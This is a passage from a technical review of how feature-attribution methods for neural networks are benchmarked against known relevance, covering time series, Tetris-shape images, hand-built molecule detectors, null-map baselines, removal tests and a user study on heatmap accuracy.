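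A smaller experiment tested the effect of data layout. Ismail and colleagues gave the same handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, to a temporal convolutional network in three forms: one feature over 784 steps, two features over 392 steps, and 28 features over 28 steps. The attribution maps were legible for the single feature and much harder to read for the other two forms. An ordinary convolutional network that received the digits as images also produced clear maps. The researchers judged these maps by eye, but the scores in the main benchmark are consistent with what they saw, because the methods there tended to find the right time steps and then mark nearly every feature in them. Suppose a series has 50 features, the relevant block covers 10 of them during 10 steps, and a map marks all 50 evenly during those steps. The map identifies every relevant step and no others, but only 100 of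 its 500 marked values are relevant, so its precision is 0.20.

Their two-step correction, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two questions:

1. Set all features at one time step to zero, compute the attribution map again, and add up the absolute changes across the map. This is the relevance of the time step.
2. If the relevance exceeds a threshold, mask one feature at a time and add up the changes in the same way. This is the relevance of the feature.
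3. Multiply the two numbers.

The correction raised the gradient's precision from 0.33 to 0.38 with the fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.33 with the moving one. It did not improve SmoothGrad's maps. If a tenth of the 50 steps pass the threshold, producing one corrected map takes about 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 attribution maps. The correction multiplies two sums of absolute changes, so its scores are never negative and its negative recall is 0, even when the original method is signed.

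### Image tasks that need different kinds of reasoning

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, vary the task, the background and the architecture in one benchmark. Their images have 64 by 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris. A model has to solve one of four tasks:

| Task | What separates the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left or an L at the bottom right, added to the background |
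| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the background |
| Moving | A T or an L in any position and rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign |

Clark and colleagues score 16 attribution methods on images whose background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. The models are a fully connected network, a convolutional network and, for the linear task only, a linear classifier. They use only images that all the models for the task classified correctly.

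Within one task and background, the networks receive the same images, so the architectures can be compared fairly. Architecture made little difference on the linear task. When the shapes moved, the convolutional network's maps were clearly better than the fully connected network's, while the fully connected network did relatively better on the multiplicative and XOR tasks. Accuracy neither explains nor reveals the gap on moving shapes, since the two networks classified them with 99.5% and 100% accuracy when the noise was smoothed.

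Scores are harder to compare between tasks, because a difference can't be attributed to non-linear reasoning alone. On independent noise, the shape's weight in the image was 0.03 for the linear task and 0.575 for the moving one, because the researchers raised it until the networks could solve the task. The moving shapes are also smaller, with 64 pixels before smoothing instead of 256. On the linear task, both shapes' positions count as relevant, since an empty corner is as informative as a full one. The prevalence is therefore about 12.5% on the linear task and 1.6% on the moving one, so a flat map would have eight times the precision on the linear task.

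The background had a more consistent effect, with scores falling in most cases when Clark and colleagues replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use the pixels next to a shape to cancel the noise inside it. This ground truth counts those pixels, called suppressors, as irrelevant, so some maps may have lost precision for correctly highlighting pixels the network used.

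The most quoted result compares attribution methods with null maps. On smoothed backgrounds, one null map, an edge detector called the Laplace filter, beat nearly every attribution method on the moving and XOR tasks. This finding is based on two scores, relevance mass accuracy and a score derived from the earth mover's distance. The second measures how far the attribution would have to move to reach the shape, scaled so that 1 is perfect. It is lenient because the longest distance in these images is 89 pixels, so a map with all its attribution 9 pixels away from the shape still gets 0.90. By top-k precision, which uses only the ranking, most attribution methods beat the null maps in most combinations of task and model.

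The edge detector probably does well because the smoothed background has no sharp edges, so almost all the edges in the images belong to the shapes. The attribution methods probably spread many small values over the background, which lowers their relevance mass accuracy but often doesn't change which pixels rank highest. The result is a good reason to include an edge detector in every image benchmark, but it doesn't show that the attribution maps contain no information about the network.

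No method scored best in every setting. DeepSHAP, Shapley value sampling and Gradient SHAP (a faster approximation that averages gradients between references and the input) performed almost the same in most settings. PatternNet, proposed partly as a remedy for suppressors, did well on the linear and XOR tasks but worse when the shapes moved. LIME scored poorly throughout, but improved in a version of the benchmark with 8 by 8 pixel images. With default settings and every pixel as a feature, LIME must fit 4,096 coefficients for the large images and only 64 for the small ones, so its low scores may be due more to the number of samples than to the task.

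Clark and colleagues score the absolute values of attributions, so their results don't show whether any method gets the signs right. They test Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, but not standard Grad-CAM.

### One method on three data types

KernelSHAP appears to depend enormously on the type of data in the benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. Its similarity to the ground truth was 0.34 on binary images, 0.007 on time series and 0.60 on tables. The similarity score treats the attributions $e_j$ and the true relevances $g_j$ as two distributions and adds up their overlap:

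$$\text{similarity} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

If both sum to 1, identical maps score 1 and maps without any overlap score 0.

| Method | Binary images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Gradient | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.64 |

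The columns differ in much more than data type. The images are silhouettes of the FunnyBirds birds, and a ResNet-50 classifies them with an F1 of 0.89. The time series trace the outlines of the same birds as distances from the centre, but a linear classifier on random convolutional features classifies them with an F1 of only 0.63. The tables have three made-up features, and a small fully connected network classifies the rows almost perfectly. KernelSHAP's settings also differ, with superpixels as features in the images, single time steps in the series (up to 1,251 of them) and the three columns in the tables.

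KernelSHAP's similarity of 0.007 on time series suggests that its maps were almost entirely blank. This is a simpler explanation than the one Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest, which is that KernelSHAP treats each step as independent, and that a small set of reference series may have made matters worse. A map of random values on all 1,251 steps would overlap considerably with almost any truth that covers long stretches of the series, so a map has to leave almost everything blank to get a similarity near zero. If KernelSHAP marked only 10 steps and the truth were spread evenly over the series, the similarity could be at most 10 / 1,251 = 0.008. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also computed the area under the ROC curve, using randomly sampled steps as negatives, and got 0.500 with a standard deviation of just 0.003. A blank map would explain this too, since nearly all the steps would be tied.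 The low similarity is therefore a reason for caution about running KernelSHAP with a thousand features, but it is little evidence about Shapley values on time series.

RISE's lead on time series needs a similar check. RISE gives every feature a positive value, so its maps can be nearly flat, and a completely flat map would have a similarity of 0.5 to a ground truth spread evenly over half the series. RISE's similarity of 0.52 may be barely better than that. Its area under the ROC curve of 0.71 is more convincing, because a flat map would get 0.5 on that measure.

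On the images, LIME ranks last by similarity but first by area under the ROC curve (0.93), because its superpixels separate the bird from the background even when it assigns relevance to the wrong part of the bird. The gradient's area under the curve is 0.50, no better than chance. The gradient's similarity scores have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so many images must have scored close to 0 and many others close to 1, with few near the mean.

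The gradient's 0.98 on tables follows almost directly from the ground truth. Every feature takes one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and its true relevance is the change in the output when it drops by one level:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x - h\,u_j) \approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}, \qquad h = 0.01$$

Here $u_j$ changes only feature $j$. The factor $h$ is the same for every feature, so it cancels when the values are rescaled to sum to 1, and the ground truth is essentially the gradient.

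Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributed relative to a reference of zero, whereas the truth here is the effect of a one-level change in each feature. For the linear model $0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.125x_3$ at the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), the one-level changes are in the proportions 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The contributions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 after rescaling. Integrated Gradients returns these contributions exactly, so its similarity to the truth is 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.14 = 0.68, close to the 0.64 in the table. KernelSHAP's score has the same explanation. Three features have only eight subsets, so its 25 samples should cover nearly all of them, and 0.60 is probably about what correct Shapley values would score against this truth.

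These comparisons don't test whether a method gets the sign of relevance right. The similarity score doesn't account for negative relevance, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compute the gradient as an absolute value. They describe taking absolute values for a figure of the time series maps, but don't make clear what they did before scoring. Signs would hardly matter for the tabular data, because the function that generates the labels increases with each of the three features, so an accurate network gives them all the same sign. In the silhouettes and time series, removing a part can raise the output, but a method gets no credit in the score for identifying that part as counter-evidence.

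### Molecules: the same decisions from different networks

Isolating the effect of architecture requires two networks that make the same decisions in different ways. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) provides such networks for molecules. A graph neural network represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and in each layer every atom receives signals from its neighbours. The benchmark has 14 hand-built networks, each detecting one motif, a particular group of connected atoms. The smallest motif has three atoms: a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. The researchers tested each network on more than five million molecules that lack its motif and found no mistakes.

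After the last layer, a final step called the readout turns the atoms' values into one output. Let $u_i$ be positive if atom $i$ has found the motif and 0 otherwise. Matuszek and colleagues use two readouts:

$$r_1 = \max_i u_i, \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - u_i)\Big)$$

Both detect whether at least one atom has found the motif, and with either one the networks classify every test molecule correctly. The attribution scores nevertheless change a lot. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 14 motifs, where the relevant features are the atoms of every copy of the motif:

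| Method | Readout $r_1$ | Readout $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Saliency maps | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

A molecule with two copies of the motif shows why. At the actual input, $u_1 = u_2 = 1$. The maximum in $r_1$ passes the gradient to only one copy, so Integrated Gradients gives that copy all the credit. With $r_2$, both values grow from 0 to 1 along the path, the output is $1 - (1-u)^2$, and each copy gets ½. Saliency maps fail with $r_2$ because the output has levelled off at the actual input, so the gradient is zero everywhere and all atoms tie. Shapley value sampling hardly changes because it uses only the outputs.

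The difference looks larger under a stricter standard, which requires all relevant atoms to rank above all others in every test molecule. Integrated Gradients met this standard for only 1 of the 14 motifs with $r_1$, and for 11 with $r_2$. This count exaggerates the gap, because one imperfect molecule among thousands is enough to fail a motif. The result for $r_1$ also depends partly on how the ground truth defines relevance. It requires credit for both copies, but when either would suffice, crediting only one is a defensible description of how a maximum works.

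Some errors remain with $r_2$. For one motif, Integrated Gradients misranked atoms in about 15% of the molecules. Atoms outside the motif can influence the output partway along the path from the reference to the actual input, and the method adds up their gradients even though they make no difference at the end of the path. To provoke this error, Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt the network for the three-atom motif with extra layers that pass redundant signals between neighbours. The rebuilt network makes the same decisions, but the share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell from 100% to 7.6%. The mean AUROC was still 0.97, so the method still found the motif but also assigned relevance to atoms around it.

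Shapley value sampling produced a perfect ranking for every tested molecule on two motifs. It did worst on the largest motif, where only 3 of 22 molecules had a perfect ranking. Taking more samples improved the rankings, especially for larger motifs, so these errors come at least partly from the sampling approximation.

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, and PGExplainer trains a small network to score each bond from the final values of the two atoms it joins. Both did little better than chance except on the three-atom motif. PGExplainer did poorly because most atoms in these hand-built networks, including many in the motif, have a final value of zero, so relevant and irrelevant bonds give it the same input. When Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt the network for the three-atom motif so that one active atom marks it unambiguously, PGExplainer's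 AUROC was 1 for every molecule. In another version, which passes the signal on to neighbouring atoms, it was 1 for only 5% of them.

GNNExplainer's failure is harder to diagnose. The researchers tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule with a simple motif, and none produced a correct map. They also replaced the network's products with minimums to test whether its sharp decision boundaries caused the failure, but that didn't help. Because these networks are unusual, the results show that both methods can fail, but not how often they fail on trained networks.

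Another model uses a more conventional kind of layer and detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. Its AUROC was 0.71 for Integrated Gradients, 0.65 for Shapley value sampling and 0.79 for saliency maps. The difference from the other models can't be attributed to the architecture alone, because the task also changed. The network also represents oxygen by a row of zeros, the same as the reference input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore can't assign any relevance to an oxygen atom, although it is relevant in the ground truth.

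Matuszek and colleagues also explain molecules without the motif, where an ideal map singles out no atom. A map passes if no attribution lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the values. Across 140,000 molecules, PGExplainer failed once and the other methods they tested never did. This result is weak evidence that the methods are accurate, because any flat map passes, and GNNExplainer produces flat maps even for molecules with the motif, where they are useless. In the fluorine test, Integrated Gradients passed for only 15% of the molecules, but many molecules in that test contain one of the two required groups, which raises the output, so a method can fail by correctly highlighting that group.

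The benchmark also doesn't test whether attributions have the correct sign. For the gradient-based methods and Shapley value sampling, an atom's score is the sum of the absolute attributions of its input values, which removes the signs. Other hand-built networks, including the vision transformers in BEAM, could be used to test them.

### Larger models and annotated regions

Nobody has hand-built a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, so studies of large models compare attribution maps with annotated regions. These annotations are weaker evidence than known relevance, because the model may use something outside the annotated region.

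Cedro and Chlebus ask whether larger vision models have better maps. They trained seven convolutional networks from scratch with the same procedure and added four pretrained models, including two vision transformers. The table shows relevance rank accuracy for photographs of cats and dogs, where a random ranking would get about 0.30:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
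|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.373 | 0.339 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.411 | 0.348 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 0.406 | 0.355 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.368 | 0.356 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 85.5 | 0.313 | 0.350 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 302.8 | 0.315 | 0.328 |

Model size has no consistent effect on the scores. Grad-CAM scores slightly higher on the largest ResNet, but in the DenseNet family its score rises and then falls as the models get larger. Pretraining has a larger effect in one case, raising Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50 from 0.373 to 0.458. Grad-CAM scores low on the transformers, but it had to be adapted to work on them and they were trained differently from the other models, so the low scores don't show that transformers are harder to explain.

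On chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, rank accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.03 for every model and method. A random ranking would score about 0.014, because the annotated area covers only 1.4% of the image. Yet most of these models classified the X-rays fairly well, with an AUC of up to 0.87. They may rely on other features of the image, as Cedro and Chlebus suggest, or the maps may miss what the models use, and the annotations aren't enough to tell which. For Integrated Gradients, dual-polarity precision was between 0.495 and 0.504 on every model and dataset, which is what random signs would give, so it doesn't help to compare the signs of the attributions either.

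*TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests five audio-language models with yes-or-no questions about artificial ten-second scenes, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. It divides each recording into 20 time windows and estimates each window's Shapley value by replacing windows with silence. The score is the share of the attribution that falls on the sounds in question, which is soft precision with time windows as features.

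The five models' accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 78.4%, while the share of attribution on the relevant sounds ranged only from 0.259 to 0.306. Morais and colleagues conclude that the better models do not get their higher accuracy from attending more to the relevant sounds. The comparison is fair because all five models had the same data, questions and attribution method. But each estimate uses only about five random orders of the windows, and the researchers advise against interpreting gaps below about 0.05. The largest gap between any two models is 0.047, so the models can't be ranked by these scores.

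The relevant sounds' share of the attribution was above chance, exceeding their share of the recording by 0.09 to 0.15. Even in about 67% to 73% of wrong answers, the relevant sounds received more attribution per second than the recording as a whole. The models seem to locate the relevant sounds but interpret them incorrectly, though a Shapley value measures only a window's effect on the output and can't confirm that the model recognised the sound.

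In this benchmark, Morais and colleagues explain the chosen answer's lead over the other answer, so a positive value means support for the chosen answer, whether it was "yes" or "no" and whether or not it was correct. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a dog barked, with "no" leading "yes" by 2 for the full recording and by 0.5 for silence. The Shapley values sum to the difference, 1.5, so positive attribution outweighs negative even though the answer is "no". If "no" had led by 3 for silence, they would sum to −1. In 24% to 39% of all cases, depending on the model, the attribution was concentrated on the right sounds but its dominant sign indicated support for the wrong answer.

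When the sound a question asks about never occurs, there is no interval to compare the attribution map with. Morais and colleagues then use only the accuracy of the answer and the attribution on other sounds, so precision and recall are missing for questions whose answer depends on a sound being absent.

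## Checking that a score means what it seems to mean

An F1 of 0.6 can be good on one task and worthless on another. An evaluator can find out which by running a few checks, starting with the ones that take the least work, such as comparing the method with a uniform map. If the method doesn't score higher than the uniform map, there is no need to run a user study.

### Compare the score with null maps

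The simplest null map gives every feature an attribution of 1. If there are $n$ features and a share $p$ of them is relevant, the total attribution is $n$, of which $pn$ falls on relevant features. Soft precision is therefore $pn/n = p$, the prevalence. Every relevant feature has the full amount, so recall is 1, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

| Prevalence | F1 of a uniform map |
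|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 |

A uniform map, which carries no information, reaches the pass mark of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues use once a third of the features are relevant. The areas they report for perfect maps on the white-pixel counter imply that only about 5% of the features in their images are relevant, so a uniform map would fall well short of 0.5 there. In the time series of Baer and colleagues where the pattern takes up 20% of the series for one class and 40% for the other, the same map would fail on the first class and pass on the second.

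A map of random values between 0 and 1 is easier to beat. Its precision is also about $p$, but its recall is about ½, so its F1 is $2p/(1+2p)$, or 0.40 at a prevalence of one third.

The easiest correction is to subtract the uniform map's F1 from the score and divide the result by one minus the uniform map's F1. Baer and colleagues correct the area under the precision-recall curve in the same way, with prevalence as the baseline. An F1 of 0.5 becomes 0.45 at a prevalence of 0.05 and only 0.07 at a prevalence of 0.30.

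Another option is to convert the scores to a common prevalence. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) works out how a classifier's precision changes with the ratio of positive to negative cases when its error rates stay the same. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the same idea for a calibrated F1. The algebra also works for soft scores. Let $R$ be the average attribution amount of the relevant features, which is soft recall, and $Q$ the average amount of the irrelevant ones. Then

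$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + \frac{1-p}{p}\,Q}$$

With $R = 0.8$ and $Q = 0.1$, F1 is 0.43 on a task with a prevalence of 0.05 and 0.79 on one with a prevalence of 0.30. Setting $p = 0.1$ in the formula gives 0.59 for both tasks, so the method did equally well on them. This assumes that $R$ and $Q$ don't change with prevalence, which is doubtful for Grad-CAM. Its blur puts false attribution around each relevant region, and larger regions have more of it around them.

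A uniform map is an easy baseline to beat on photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) cites a finding that a preference for the centre explained most of the success of methods that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. A bright blob in the centre is therefore a useful null map, as is the edge detector that compared so well with Clark and colleagues' attribution methods. It also helps to score each map against the ground truth of a different image. If the score hardly falls, the map contains little information specific to the image it was made for.

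### Check whether the method follows conspicuous features

A method can beat all these null maps because the relevant features happen to stand out. *Feature salience* tests this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful shortcut.
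- In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it said nothing about the class.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 on balanced data, while the networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both.

The researchers then computed attributions for the same test images with and without the watermark, using five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeconvNet and two variants of LRP. They divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever data the network had been trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2%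 to 3%.

The ratio is soft precision divided by prevalence. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, a prevalence of 0.12, so a ratio of 2 means a precision of about 0.24. On a benchmark with the watermark as its planted feature, these methods would have twice the precision of a uniform map. They would get much the same score on a network trained only on images without watermarks.

*Feature salience* concludes that the maps mainly reflect conspicuous structure and depend very little on what the network learned. The first claim is well supported, at least for these methods and this kind of network, but the second goes further than the experiment justifies. A network that treats the watermark as noise may still use its pixels to cancel it, and even the networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when one appeared. Some attribution to the watermark was therefore probably correct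 in all three cases.

The researchers also took absolute values, which may have removed the difference they were looking for. Suppose four watermark pixels have attributions for "dog" of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the network with the shortcut, and 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 in a network that cancels the watermark. With absolute values, the ratio is the same for both networks, but the signed sums are 0.4 and 0.

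A further experiment inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white instead of black. The networks classified just as well, but Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area received without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. The formulas for Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP partly explain this. Both multiply gradients by the distance from a reference of 0, and a light watermark is far from black but close to white.

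An evaluator can run a version of this check by keeping the same images and changing the model. In a hand-built network, they need only disconnect one feature and see whether its attribution disappears.

The check also exposes a weakness in the colour counter. Every coloured pixel is relevant to the probability and the background isn't, so a map that marks whatever differs from the background gets an unsigned F1 of 1 without using the network at all. DeepSHAP's pass on the unsigned test is therefore weak evidence. On the white-pixel counter, the image itself matches the known relevance, so using it as the attribution map would tie for first place with Integrated Gradients. The test of positive relevance is harder to pass this way. If the winning colour has 28% of the coloured pixels, a map that marks every coloured pixel gets a positive F1 of only 0.44.

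### Repeat the evaluation with other seeds and settings

A single score doesn't show how much of a method's lead depends on the particular images, the network's random starting weights or the method's settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that attributions for one prediction can differ between settings of a single method as well as between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which changing the reference of Integrated Gradients from zero to the mean reversed the sign of the attributions for most features.

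*Playing the network backward* reports an interval for every score. In the pointing game, SmoothGrad scored 0.789 (0.756 to 0.821) and the plain gradient scored 0.556 (0.515 to 0.596), so SmoothGrad's lead is clear. Integrated Gradients scored 0.635 (0.596 to 0.676) when it evaluated the gradient at 100 points on its path, and 0.604 (0.563 to 0.642) with 50 points. Its lead over the plain gradient is less certain, because the 50-point interval overlaps the plain gradient's.

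Two methods' intervals can overlap even when one method is better. If one method scores 0.02 higher than the other on every image, it is clearly better on that test set, but the intervals will overlap when scores vary widely between images. It is better to calculate the difference for each image and report an interval for the mean difference.

The sources of variation should stay separate. When scores vary between repeated runs of KernelSHAP on one network, KernelSHAP needs more samples. Variation between trained networks is ambiguous, since each network may use different features. Hand-built networks avoid this ambiguity because an evaluator can, for example, redraw the random weights in the colour counter without changing any of its outputs on ordinary images. A change in the score must then come from the attribution method.

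The evaluator should try the plausible reference inputs and rescaling rules and report the range of scores. Using the test images' ground truth to pick the best combination would inflate the score. When two methods still disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output at the same resolution, then comparing their references and definitions of absence, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. The methods really disagree only if none of these explains the gap.

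### Compare with tests that need no ground truth

Most evaluations of attribution methods have no answer key and measure how the output reacts to changes in the input. If such a test ranks methods as F1 does, the two support each other. Zhang and colleagues compared F1 with three of these tests:

- **Deletion** replaces pixels with black, starting with the highest attribution, and records how fast the predicted class's probability falls.
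- **Insertion** starts from a black image, restores the pixels in the same order and records how fast the probability rises.
- **Sensitivity-N** replaces $N$ randomly chosen pixels, repeats this 100 times, and correlates the change in the output with the sum of the replaced pixels' attributions.

The table shows Spearman's rank correlation with the F1 ranking. The last two rows are recalculated from the ranks in the paper's appendix because those ranks don't reproduce the published correlations.

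| Colour counter | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic channels, published | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| No erratic channels, published | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Erratic channels, recalculated | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| No erratic channels, recalculated | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In both versions, all three tests agree less with F1 when the network reacts erratically to unfamiliar colours. The cause is the replacement colour, black, which is unfamiliar to this network. Suppose black at one position raises the "red" logit by 1.5. Replacing a red pixel there with black subtracts 1 for the lost red pixel and adds 1.5 for the black one, so the logit rises by 0.5. The test then treats a pixel that supports "red" as evidence against "red", and penalises a map for ranking that pixel highly.

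Insertion is probably the worst affected because it restores the top pixels to an almost entirely black image, whereas deletion removes them from a nearly intact one.

A method's error can raise its score on a test. With the erratic channels, Integrated Gradients ranks seventh of eight by F1 but first on both insertion and deletion. It probably used a black reference, the same colour that these tests insert, so its attributions and the tests contain the same mistake.

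The correlations are too uncertain to compare in detail. With eight methods, swapping the first and last in one of two identical rankings lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.17. A correlation must exceed about 0.74 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only one published value in the table does. The two F1 rankings also seem to use different ground truths, which may explain part of the change.

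On the white-pixel counter, where black is the background, the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00. This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt insertion and deletion to this network, and the adapted versions count the white pixels found so far, which are the same pixels the ground truth marks. The ranking also included a random map and a constant map, which were easy to place near the bottom.

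Similar problems appear with trained networks. Baer and colleagues compared the area under the precision-recall curve with a score based on removing the most and the least attributed time steps first. The two correlated only weakly and often differed on which class had the better attributions. The ground truth may partly explain this mismatch, since a network needn't use the whole planted pattern. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing removal tests often distinguish poorly between established attribution methods and random maps. Null maps should therefore go through these tests too.

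Retraining the network on the altered images makes them part of its training data, but it creates a problem for attributions with negative values. The standard test removes the features with the highest attributions, retrains the network, and counts a large drop in accuracy in the attribution method's favor. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that features with negative attributions remain after this removal and can still reveal the class. In their experiments, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and plain gradients all scored worse than random removal.

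Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them, or ranking by absolute value before removal. When they kept the top features, Integrated Gradients came first on all three small datasets. They count this in favour of the new test because Integrated Gradients should win in theory. That reasoning is somewhat circular, and a trial on a hand-built network would be more convincing. In their faster variant, which retrains only the network's last layer, Integrated Gradients did little better than random on a vision transformer, so the test doesn't favour it everywhere.

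*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats removal tests as complementary evidence because their results depend on the replacement values, the regions removed and the order of removal. This is sensible for trained networks. If a removal test contradicts F1 on a hand-built network, however, the evaluator should suspect the replacement value first.

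### Ask whether a higher score helps people

Even a trustworthy difference in F1 may not matter to people who use the maps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people. Participants saw a jagged curve of 200 time steps and predicted whether an AI would label it A or B. The label depended on a peak or a valley hidden in 30 of the steps, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. There was no real AI, so the researchers could control exactly how correct the heatmap was. They shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one of these levels. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

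| Overlap | Participants | Share of correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and it was also lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, probably because most people were already close to guessing at 70%.

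A shifted region has the same length as the true one, so an overlap of 85% gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.85 (before the noise that the researchers added to every heatmap). A pass mark of 0.5 is therefore below the scores of even the worst heatmaps in this study, which were almost useless to participants. An improvement from 0.55 to 0.70 didn't help participants either, though it would look substantial in a results table.

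Even with a perfect heatmap (100% overlap), only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, and many others stayed near chance. People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100%.

These results don't establish a general minimum for F1, because the study covers only one simple pattern and one kind of error. A heatmap that marks all 30 relevant steps and 26 others scattered along the curve also has an F1 of 0.70, but people might still spot the peak. No group worked without a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just didn't help them.

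### What to report

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no standard protocol. Readers therefore can't assume they know how an F1 score was computed. The examples below describe a hypothetical evaluation of Grad-CAM, with its final ReLU removed, on the colour counter.

| Item | Example |
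|---|---|
| Source of truth | Hand-set weights: red pixels +1, green pixels −1, all others 0 |
| Output explained | "Red" logit minus "green" logit |
| Sign handling | Positive and negative parts scored separately |
| Rule for 0/0 | Left undefined, with the number of affected maps |
| Normalisation | Each map divided by its largest absolute value |
| Prevalence | 2% supporting, 1% opposing |
| Null maps | Positive F1 of 0.04 for a uniform map and 0.57 for a map of all coloured pixels |
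| Spread | Interval over images, and range over five sets of random weights |
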